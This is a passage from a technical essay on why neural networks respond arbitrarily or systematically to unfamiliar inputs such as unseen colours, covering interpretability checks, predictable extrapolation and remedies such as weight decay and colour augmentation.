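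The cases in the last two columns are the hardest to tell apart, because both networks could have the same weights. The formula A + B − 0.5 also labels the blurred squares correctly, since it gives them a score of +0.5. Only one of the networks had to respond to blue to fit its training data. Retraining reveals this difference only if the answers vary between runs. If they do not, one would have to look for training images that the network gets wrong when the blue cue is removed.

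A real network may also combine several of these mechanisms. The silent unit in the illustration has untrained blue weights too, and in a deeper network a random response in the first layer can activate well-trained units in later layers. A test on one layer then measures only that layer's contribution to the answer.

### Searching for units worth testing

Large networks have too many units to test each one in all these ways, so researchers have looked for methods to pick out suspicious ones. In *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to alter images so that the total output of one chosen channel rises or falls. In most tests, the altered output was between a third and three times its original value. They then checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They compared how strongly pairs of channels vary together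 on altered images and on training images to decide which channels to examine further.

They tried this on classifiers with deliberate defects. They gave two digit classifiers extra training images of thickened or swollen digits, all labelled 0, and trained a face classifier to identify everyone with green hair as the same person. The digit classifiers were 99% accurate on normal digits but only 1% or 2% accurate on the distorted ones. In each classifier, one of the five channels with the highest scores turned out to be linked to the defect. Altering that channel's output produced these error rates:

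| Channel output, relative to the original image | Thickened digits | Swollen digits | Green hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 2.0 times | 31.8% | 16.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.7 to 3.0 times | 67.8% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.4 to 4.5 times | 89.0% | 90.2% | 89.4% |

A response that gets worse outside the familiar range can be entirely a product of training. The classifiers learned their errors from wrong labels, yet the errors increase as the channel moves further from its original value, as one might expect of leftover random weights. Choi and colleagues also tested a publicly available driving network and found that some of the altered images, including ones with a different colour tone, led to wrong steering decisions.

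The method is limited for unseen colours because its image generator learns only features that occur in the training images, so a generator trained on red shapes would have no examples of blue ones. The method's coverage measure could still be useful without the generator. Coverage is the share of channels whose total output on at least one test image exceeds their highest total on any training image. Measuring it on ordinary blue shapes would show how many channels exceed their training maximum when the colour is new. The shapes would need to be the same sizes as in training, since a larger shape also increases the total.

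*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that looks for units that differ from the rest of their layer. For each unit, the method finds inputs that activate it strongly, then counts two units as similar if they respond in similar ways to each other's inputs. These inputs can be real images, chosen by splitting a dataset into blocks and taking the most activating image from each, or artificial images generated by a search procedure. In popular image classifiers, the outlier units often detected things unrelated to the intended task, such as watermarks.

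DORA cannot examine a silent unit using real images. It scales each unit's outputs to a standard deviation of 1, which is impossible if they are all zero, and no training image activates the unit more than any other. Artificial inputs can activate many silent units, but these images may look nothing like a blue circle. Outlier status is also weak evidence of where a unit's weights came from. A watermark detector can be an outlier even though it was trained, and a unit with random blue weights may look typical because its neighbours have random blue weights too. The distances can therefore help identify units to examine, but finding out whether training determined their responses still requires redrawing their weights.

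## What can be concluded about a network from its response to unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers often use unfamiliar inputs to find out what a network has learned, reasoning that its response must reflect a learned concept or goal. For example, when Langosco and colleagues offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line, it mostly went to the gem, which suggests that it had learned to seek yellow things. The tests in the previous section can trace such a response to particular weights, but how much the response reveals about the network's training is a separate question.

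### How much evidence one response provides

If the red-shapes network labels a blue circle "square", training may have taught it that blue means "square", or its blue weights may be random. The first explanation would make this answer almost certain. Under the second, it could still occur by chance, as it did in about 35% of the redraws of the two-unit network. The answer is therefore almost three times as likely under the first explanation, so someone who initially considered the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 74%.

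Testing more blue circles on the same network adds almost nothing, because the same random weights process all of them. A thousand blue circles labeled "square" would establish how this network behaves, but would still be a single random draw. Likewise, testing a maze agent in 1,000 mazes measures its preference precisely but gives no information about what another seed would produce. Retraining with a new seed provides a new draw. If the blue weights were random, ten networks with different seeds would all answer "square" only about once in 36,000 attempts.

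If networks trained from different seeds respond the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation, but they may still not have learned the concept the experimenter has in mind. For example, some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents probably relied mainly on the green plane, so "seeks yellow" and "seeks lines" would both be poor descriptions of them. A choice between two objects eliminates only the rules that predict the other choice, and usually many rules remain.

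Ramanauskas and Şimşek also acknowledge that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful generalisation. This limitation weakens the case against the inference. They expect that agents trained on more complex images would have genuine preferences for colour or shape.

### Images designed to excite a unit

Feature visualisation applies the same inference to single units. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's output. If the picture looks like feathers, a researcher may conclude that the unit detects feathers. But the picture is itself an unfamiliar input, outside the training distribution, and it usually produces a much higher output than any photograph does.

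Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these pictures in the same way as photographs. They used Inception-V1, a photograph classifier, and visualised the units of its last layer. Each of these units stands for one class, so its intended meaning is known. For every layer, they measured how strongly the activity for one image correlated with the activity for another, and then rescaled the results:

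similarity = (P − D) / (S − D)

Here P is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of the same class, S is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and D is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For instance, if S is 0.5, D is 0.3 and P is 0.32, the similarity is 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between activity for photographs and activity for visualisations was close to zero. Activity for cat photographs differed about as much from activity for a cat visualisation as from activity for pizza photographs. The similarity rose only in the last third of the layers. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

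Low values in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because a visualisation can be informative even if its fine textures differ from those of photographs. But the low values continued into layers that researchers believe respond to parts of objects. The higher values near the output are weak evidence for the method, because the search is designed to make the last unit very active and could do so by an unusual route. Geirhos and colleagues tested only one network with one visualisation method, so other combinations might do better.

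They also modified a ResNet-50 so that silent units dominated its visualisations while its predictions on natural images stayed the same. All 512 units of one layer produced nearly identical visualisations, but accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not change. This proves that silent units can mislead a researcher, but not that they do so in ordinary networks. The risk is plausible, though, because a search for extreme outputs may well reach images that activate silent units.

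### What a perfect visualisation leaves open

Even a perfect search for the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible outputs would reveal little about its other responses. Suppose we know both images and their outputs. If we always guess that the output on another image is halfway between the two extremes, the error is at most half the range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method can use a unit's two extreme images and their outputs to predict its other outputs with a guaranteed error smaller than half the range between those two outputs. For any unit, another possible unit has the same extreme images and outputs, but the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No method can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the output is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

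A unit with two inputs shows why. Let its output be

a × red + (1 − a) × blue

where a is between 0 and 1 and so are the colour values. For every a, the output is highest on magenta, at 1, and lowest on black, at 0. On pure red the output is a, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. The visualisation is correct, but it does not reveal how the unit responds to either colour alone. Knowing that the unit is linear does not help unless it has only one input. Knowing that its output changes very slowly from one image to the next can be enough to answer the easier question.

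These are worst-case results, so a visualisation could still be a good guide to how a unit responds to most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they advise combining it with other methods, such as looking at real images that excite the unit.

### Meaningful patterns in random directions

Using real images also has pitfalls. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most excited a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction. They calculated this score by multiplying the output of each unit in a layer by a random number and adding the results.

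"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found that the handwritten digits selected by a single unit shared features, such as a round stroke at the bottom. Digits selected by a random direction, meaning a random mixture of units, also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left. The paper found the same with AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, and concluded that single high-level units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them. A likely reason is that the layer already places similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another.

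Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, and later measurements partly contradict them. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts matched by the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. A random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them, lowered the count by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the same method, reports a significant reduction in both networks it tested. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Whether single units are more interpretable than mixtures of units therefore seems to depend on the network and the layer.

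These random directions show that a common theme among the images that most activate a unit is weak evidence that training gave the unit this theme. But the directions are all mixtures of units in trained networks, so they don't show how an untrained filter would respond.

### Interpretable results from random networks

A stricter control randomises the network itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders (which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned items) on trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights.

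Another language model then described the text that activated each item. To test each description, the model used it to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the item. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. The scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred.

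Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable items in a model with random weights because the text is already structured. A word normally enters the model as the same vector each time, and random weights change this vector without erasing the regularity. In one model with its initial random weights, an item responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each item. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Because of this difference, the researchers do not rule out that sparse autoencoders find things the model has learned. They claim only that a high average score does not prove it.

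In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The rest of the autoencoder could adapt to the random parts, much as later layers in an image classifier adapt to random filters. In a test on artificial data with known components, three of four standard designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the components.

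The scores from these two studies do not apply to convolutional networks, because a word recurs in the same form, while a blue square's pixel values change with lighting, size and position. Both studies also used ordinary text, not unfamiliar inputs. The result may not even hold for all transformers. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that particular words are. It is unclear whether photographs are more like chess or text in this respect.

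Before attributing meaning to a unit's response to blue, we can, as a control, apply the same measure to a network with random weights. Some responses that seem meaningful would also appear in the random network. For example, Saxe and colleagues proved that certain units with random filters respond most strongly to stripes, so finding a stripe detector is not evidence of training.

### When strange inputs give predictable outputs

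There is also strong evidence that responses to unfamiliar inputs are often systematic. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become stranger, a network's output often drifts towards a constant. This constant is approximately the best output the network could give if it had to ignore the input:

constant = the value of c that minimises the average of L(c, label) over the training examples

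With the usual loss for classifiers, the best constant output is the list of class frequencies. If 70% of the training shapes are squares and the rest are circles, that output is 70% "square" and 30% "circle". With squared error, the best constant output is the average label.

They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers, and with three types of loss. The unfamiliar images included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training images. The better the classifier did, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the constant. The pattern held fairly consistently across datasets, with five training runs for each.

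Some of the networks predicted both a number and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, their predicted uncertainty grew, as the constant solution requires, so not all outputs shrink on such inputs.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues explain the drift by a loss of signal in the later layers. Suppose two units feed into a score with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and their outputs on training images are 5 and 0. The score is 5 plus the bias. An unfamiliar image produces outputs of 1 and 4.9, which are about as strong overall but come mostly from the second unit, which the training images did not activate. The score falls to 1 plus the bias. If this happens in several layers, little of the input signal is left and the biases determine the output. In the trained networks they examined, the combined effect of the biases was close to the best constant.

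In the same example, large leftover random weights could prevent the drift. If w₂ had kept an initial value of 0.5 or −0.5, the score would be 3.45 or −1.45 plus the bias, depending on the seed. The drift therefore requires leftover weights to be small compared with trained ones. They seem to have been small in the networks that Kang, Setlur and colleagues examined, because the signal weakened in later layers as the images became stranger. Weight decay cannot be the whole reason, because the researchers trained some of the networks, including those for faces and skin lesions, without it.

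They also used the drift to make a network more cautious. The network predicted the reward for each possible decision, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one of them without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as they added more noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. This method could not work if the network's response to unfamiliar inputs were purely random.

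### Limits and exceptions

None of these experiments used a colour plane that had been blank in training. The networks learned mostly from photographs, which leave far fewer directions untrained than pure red shapes on black do. The results are therefore good evidence about how networks respond to noise and changes of style, but weaker evidence about how they respond to the blue square.

A network's label can also be arbitrary even when its output probabilities are predictable. If squares and circles are equally common, two networks might both stay close to the constant, but with one giving "square" a probability of 52% and the other 48%, they would choose opposite labels. Recording only the labels would make the seed appear to have a strong effect, even though it barely changed the probabilities.

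For a maze agent, the corresponding constant would presumably be a fixed mixture of moves, which would make it wander. The agents that walked efficiently to a line in a new colour did not behave this way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future research.

They report two exceptions. One was a digit classifier whose outputs moved further from the constant on adversarial images. The other was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Its estimates rose when they added impulse noise to the photographs. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, its response to the noise reflected something it had learned, though this was a shortcut and not the concept of age. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

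Adversarial images can have systematic effects too. Szegedy and colleagues computed small changes to handwritten digits that made one network misclassify all of them, then showed the altered digits to other networks. Images designed for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100 units per layer. Images designed for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some altered images also misled networks trained on a completely different set of handwritten digits.

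The leftover weights of two separately initialised networks are independent, so they cannot explain why the networks make the same mistakes. These mistakes probably come from something in the data or training method that both networks share. But in these two networks, neither of which was convolutional, most of the altered images did not transfer from one to the other, so much of the effect was specific to one network.

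Coherent behaviour is a further sign of structure. In the maze experiments described earlier, Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found largely consistent preferences among new objects in the 108 agents that had trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze. But with only one seed per agent, they could not show that the same preferences would survive retraining.

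### Which claims survive retraining?

"The network learned X" can mean several things, and they require different evidence. The table applies this to a blue circle with the label "square":

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | After retraining with a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| This network labels blue circles "square" | Tests on many blue circles | May no longer be true |
| This network uses blue to recognise familiar squares | Removing the blue from familiar squares changes its answers | May no longer be true if another cue can replace blue |
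| This training procedure usually produces networks that label blue circles "square" | Agreement across many seeds | Remains true, but a few networks may differ |
| The training images leave the answer open | Two networks that fit these images equally well but disagree about blue circles | Remains true |

Much less evidence is needed for the last claim than for the third. Two networks that disagree are enough to show that the training images leave the answer open, but even complete agreement among a few networks is weak evidence of a general tendency. If n networks all give the same answer, the share of seeds that would give another answer could, at the 95% confidence level, still be as high as

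1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for five networks, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred.

The third claim is also limited to one training procedure. In the earlier example of two redundant units, nearly every seed led to classification by colour because the colour unit had the stronger output. Another architecture could reverse this on the same images. A claim about what networks learn from the task itself should therefore hold across different architectures and optimisers as well as different seeds.

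To decide whether a response is arbitrary, we should compare the probabilities, not just the labels, that networks trained from different random seeds give for the same input. Confident disagreement suggests that the response is arbitrary, while confident agreement suggests that it is systematic. If all the networks give probabilities close to the class frequencies in the training data, they have probably fallen back on a constant prediction.

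This last possibility can look like a learned concept. Suppose 70% of the red training shapes are squares. If every network drifts to the constant, each will assign a probability of about 70% to "square" when shown a blue circle, even though none has learned anything about blue. Retraining with 30% squares would expose the mistake, because the answer would change to "circle". Retraining with only new seeds would not, because the answer would stay the same.

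## What makes these responses less arbitrary?

When networks with different seeds respond differently to a blue circle, we can shrink the untrained weights, delete them, or add images that train them. Which of these helps depends on why the responses differ. Shrinking untrained weights, for example, won't remove a difference that arises because the networks learned different cues.

### Smaller initial weights

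The lower limit that Melamed and colleagues proved for the leftover response has a matching upper limit. Suppose the first-layer weights of their two-layer network start with a standard deviation of β. With the same high probability as before, the slope of the output along the unused directions is at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

where ℓ is the number of unused directions and k of the m units are active. For the 32 × 32 image without blue, with half the units active, standard initial weights put the slope between 0.29 and 0.58. Dividing those weights by 78 lowers the upper limit to about 0.007. Melamed and colleagues suggest a reduction of this size because a change to the unused pixels must then be roughly as large as the image itself to move the output by 1.

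Their experiments used much milder reductions. In the five-layer network trained on seven points, the boundary between the classes had passed close to the points. When they divided the initial weights of all five layers by 3, it ran almost at right angles to the line of points. (They also tripled the learning rate for that run.)

They then trained a three-layer network on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space, and another on handwritten digits reduced to their 32 most variable directions. This time they shrank only the first layer's initial weights, by various factors, and measured how much an adversarial attack had to change the input to alter the answer. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to fool with changes in directions the data didn't use, but made almost no difference to attacks within the directions it did use, as one would expect of a remedy that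 acts only on untrained weights.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report a similar benefit for ordinary digit images. Pixels near the border are black throughout training, so the weights attached to them in a fully connected network are untrained, like those of a blank blue plane. They drew initial weights uniformly between −b and b, with b from 0.001 to 1, and trained without weight decay. Smaller values of b gave better accuracy on most kinds of corrupted digits.

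How arbitrary the responses are depends on the size of the untrained weights relative to the trained ones. If batch normalisation follows a filter, shrinking the filter's red and blue weights by the same factor after training has almost no effect once we recompute the stored means and variances on the training images, because the normalisation then scales the filter's output back up.

### Weight decay

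Weight decay has the same effect during training. Melamed and colleagues prove that the upper limit falls by the same factor as the untrained weights, (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. With the earlier learning rate (η = 0.1) and decay coefficient (λ = 0.0005), matching the 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps. In their experiments on seven points, decay moved the boundary much as small initial weights did, in both two-layer and five-layer networks.

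For deeper networks, weight decay has been proved to reduce the random response only when there is no ReLU. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks that reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements, when all the training signals lie in a few directions. They show that the training error first falls quickly to a level that depends on the decay coefficient. The response to unused directions then fades over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), while the training error stays low. Stopping training as soon as the error is low may therefore leave much of the random response in place.

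Stronger decay removed this response faster in the experiments, but it also left a larger training error, roughly ten times the decay coefficient. Deeper networks lost more of the random response, which the proof does not explain. Decay also made a five-layer ReLU network more robust to noise. However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for data that vary a little in every direction, as photographs do.

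How much weight decay matters also depends on the initial weights. Izmailov and colleagues trained digit classifiers with weight decay penalties from 0 to 0.1. A penalty helped against some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, but leaving it out did little harm overall. They attribute this to the small initial weights.

### Deleting weights and units

If the blue plane was zero in every training image, we can set all the blue slices to zero without changing any output on red shapes. Supplying a blank blue plane at test time has the same effect. Both methods remove the random response to blue, but they also remove any information about a blue shape, as weight decay does when it shrinks the slices to zero.

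If two input planes were always identical during training, only the difference between their weight slices is untrained, and we can remove it by replacing both slices with their average. The response to yellow stays the same, and red and green each contribute half as much as yellow. Half may be too little to activate a unit. For example, if a unit has a bias of −0.25 and yellow contributes 0.4, the unit outputs 0.15 on yellow. Red contributes only 0.2, so the unit outputs nothing. Networks trained from different seeds may then respond consistently to a red line, but only because they all fail to detect it.

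Removing silent units blocks only the responses that pass through them. It leaves active units that have a trained red slice and a random blue one, so blue inputs can still produce arbitrary responses through those units. Zeroing the blue slices blocks both routes. It makes a blue shape indistinguishable from black, so any first-layer unit that is silent on black is also silent on the shape. Ordinary pruning is a poor substitute because it can leave large untrained weights in place.

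### Training on other colours

Varied training colours give the missing directions a training signal instead of removing them. Colour jitter, which randomly alters an image's colours, is the most common method, but not every setting reaches the blue weights. Consider a pure red shape on black:

- Changing the brightness leaves the blue plane at zero.
- Lowering the contrast blends the image with a uniform grey. The blue plane becomes a constant, and its weights act as a second bias.
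- Lowering the saturation puts some blue on the shape, but always the same amount as green, so the difference between the two slices stays untrained.
- Changing the hue can produce blue without green.

A faint trace of blue may also do little to shape the network's response if red is enough to tell squares from circles. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* reports that when the directions in which the data vary strongly already separate the classes, the best boundary depends only on those directions.

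Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, changed colours more drastically. They passed training images through a convolutional layer with three output channels, drawing new random weights each time. A 1 × 1 filter only recolours the image, whereas larger filters, up to 7 × 7, also distort its texture. Large shapes survive because random weights usually turn similar patches into similar outputs. In one version, the researchers blended the result with the original image in random proportions. They could also add a consistency penalty, which increases as the network's predictions for three random versions of an image differ more from their average.

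They trained a small network on 10,000 greyscale digits and tested it on four other collections of digits, some of them in colour. They also used PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. There they fine-tuned AlexNet on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Training images | Other digits | Sketches | Photographs |
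|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.5% | 55.3% | 86.8% |
| Greyscale, also in testing | 55.0% | 60.1% | 83.9% |
| Colour jitter | 57.0% | 62.4% | 84.6% |
| Blended random convolutions | 71.2% | 69.7% | 86.6% |
| The same with the consistency penalty | 72.9% | 72.0% | 81.8% |

Recolouring alone accounts for most of the gain on digits. When Xu and colleagues applied random 1 × 1 filters to just 10% of the training images, accuracy rose to 69.2%. Jitter cannot add colour to a grey digit, so the three colour planes stay identical and the network gets no training on differences between them. A random 1 × 1 filter makes the planes differ, which could explain part of its advantage over jitter. But random filters can also turn a light digit on a dark background into a dark digit on a light one, and this may matter just as much.

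Blended random convolutions raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes from 20.2% to 30.7%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from 88.2% to 72.7%. Random convolutions without blending gave 28.8% on sketches and 83.7% on photographs. Sketches lack both colour and most texture, so none of these tests isolates the response to an unseen colour.

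In a recent comparison on medical images, changing colour worked better than changing geometry. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) introduces a method that gives a training image the colour statistics of another, randomly chosen one. Its balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, averaged 0.58 across changes of clinical setting, compared with 0.55 for colour jitter and 0.42 to 0.44 for random erasing, flips and crops. However, the method takes its colours from the training set, so it could not add blue to a set of purely red images.

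The best method also depends on how the inputs are expected to change. For agents that learn from images, *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolutions worked better when colours changed, and overlaying other pictures worked better when a video replaced the background.

Converting both training and test images to greyscale removes the colour directions. With the usual formula, a blue shape comes out about 38% as bright as a red one. If the network can still recognise shapes at the lower brightness, it can distinguish a blue square from a blue circle without having trained on blue.

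### When colour carries information

A network that ignores colour will fail when only colour distinguishes two objects, but an ordinary benchmark may not reveal this. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested robot-control models trained on images with simple colour augmentation. On one set of tasks, a model succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour images and 90.5% with greyscale ones. The tasks rarely required it to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour, so it didn't need to learn to use colour during training.

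The loss in performance varies by class. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) found that the ImageNet classes sensitive to greyscale conversion were not the same as those sensitive to changes in saturation. Xu and colleagues add that ignoring texture may hurt performance when a network must distinguish very similar categories.

### Choosing between redundant cues

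Networks trained from different random seeds can be made to respond alike and still rely on the wrong cue. In the example of red squares and green circles, where each network has one weight for colour and one for shape, weight decay only makes every network favour neither class for a green square. Small initial weights make the networks favour the stronger cue, whether or not it is the one the designer intended.

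Adding a labelled green square to the training set would settle whether the network classifies by shape or colour. If the target is 1, then w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0, and the network classifies by shape. If the target is 0, the weights are reversed and it classifies by colour. The image is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the designer's label. In practice the training set needs many such images, because a few exceptions change the weights slowly.

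When we recolour an image and keep its label, we make the same decision automatically. If we gave the yellow line in the maze a random colour in every game and still rewarded the agent for reaching it, we would teach the agent to seek lines, which would be wrong if we wanted it to seek yellow things.

An explicit constraint also makes these responses less arbitrary. In the two-weight example, any penalty on w₁ alone drives it to zero, because w₂ can fit the data by itself. The consistency penalty of Xu and colleagues is a constraint of this kind for real images. In the table above, it improved accuracy on sketches but reduced it on photographs.

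### Averaging over seeds

Another option is to train several networks and average their outputs. If the random responses are equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging ten networks reduces the standard deviation of these responses by a factor of about three. Disagreement between the networks is also a sign that the answer is arbitrary.

Random responses do not always cancel out, because a unit's output is never negative after ReLU. With Kaiming weights and no bias, a unit's response to a blue patch of intensity 1 averages 0.33 over many seeds, and later layers may respond to this positive average.

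Izmailov and colleagues prove a related result for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the data. These sets keep their full random spread along unused directions, and the average prediction still depends on inputs that were always zero in training. In an earlier experiment that they cite, such an average classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a single ordinary network trained with a weight penalty classified 69% correctly. Averaging ten ordinary networks worked better than Bayesian averaging on most corruptions. Shrinking the untrained weights before averaging therefore seems best.

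They also tried two ways of restricting the random weights in Bayesian networks. Giving the weights little spread along directions in which the training images barely vary raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%, but hardly helped with brightness or fog. Those corruptions add a similar amount to every pixel, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. Pushing that sum towards zero greatly improved accuracy on images with these corruptions, but not on those with Gaussian noise. For a uniform blue patch, the response depends on the sum of the filter's blue-channel weights, so pushing that sum to zero should remove the response in the patch's interior and leave one only at its edges.

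Averaging cannot correct a mistake that every network makes. Ten skin-lesion classifiers that all rely on doctors' ink marks would agree with one another, and their average would be just as wrong.

### The blue patch under each remedy

The two-unit network shows how much shrinking and deleting achieve. Assume that training produces the same red slices and biases of −0.1 in every case, and that weight decay uses the settings above. For a fully blue shape, the two seeds used earlier then give these scores, where a positive score means "square":

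| Remedy | Standard deviation of a filter's blue sum | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Share of all seeds with a non-zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | +0.60 | −0.50 | 70% |
| Initial weights divided by 3 | 0.27 | +0.13 | −0.10 | 59% |
| Weight decay, 10,000 steps | 0.50 | +0.32 | −0.26 | 66% |
| Weight decay, 20,000 steps | 0.30 | +0.16 | −0.12 | 60% |
| Weight decay, 100,000 steps | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | Almost none |
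| Blue slices set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Moderate weight decay makes the arbitrary responses weaker but not much rarer. After 20,000 steps, the scores are about a quarter of their original size, but 60% of seeds still give the blue shape a label, so a test that recorded only labels would show little improvement. By about 39,000 steps, the blue sums in both example networks are too small to overcome the biases, so their scores are exactly zero.

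A score of zero for both a blue square and a blue circle does not distinguish between them. To get a positive score for one and a negative score for the other, we would have to train the network on blue shapes or convert its images to greyscale.
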